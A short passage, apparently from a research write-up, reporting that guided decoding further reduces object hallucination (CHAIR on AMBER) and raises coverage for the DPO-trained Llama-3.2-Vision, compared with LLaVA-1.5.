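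Developers can also combine preference training with guided decoding. Llama-3.2-Vision had already gone through DPO, and guided decoding with w = 0.5 still reduced its CHAIR on AMBER from 6.1% to 4.8% and raised coverage from 66.0% to 68.9%. Precision improved less than it did for LLaVA-1.5, as one would expect from a model that started with fewer errors.
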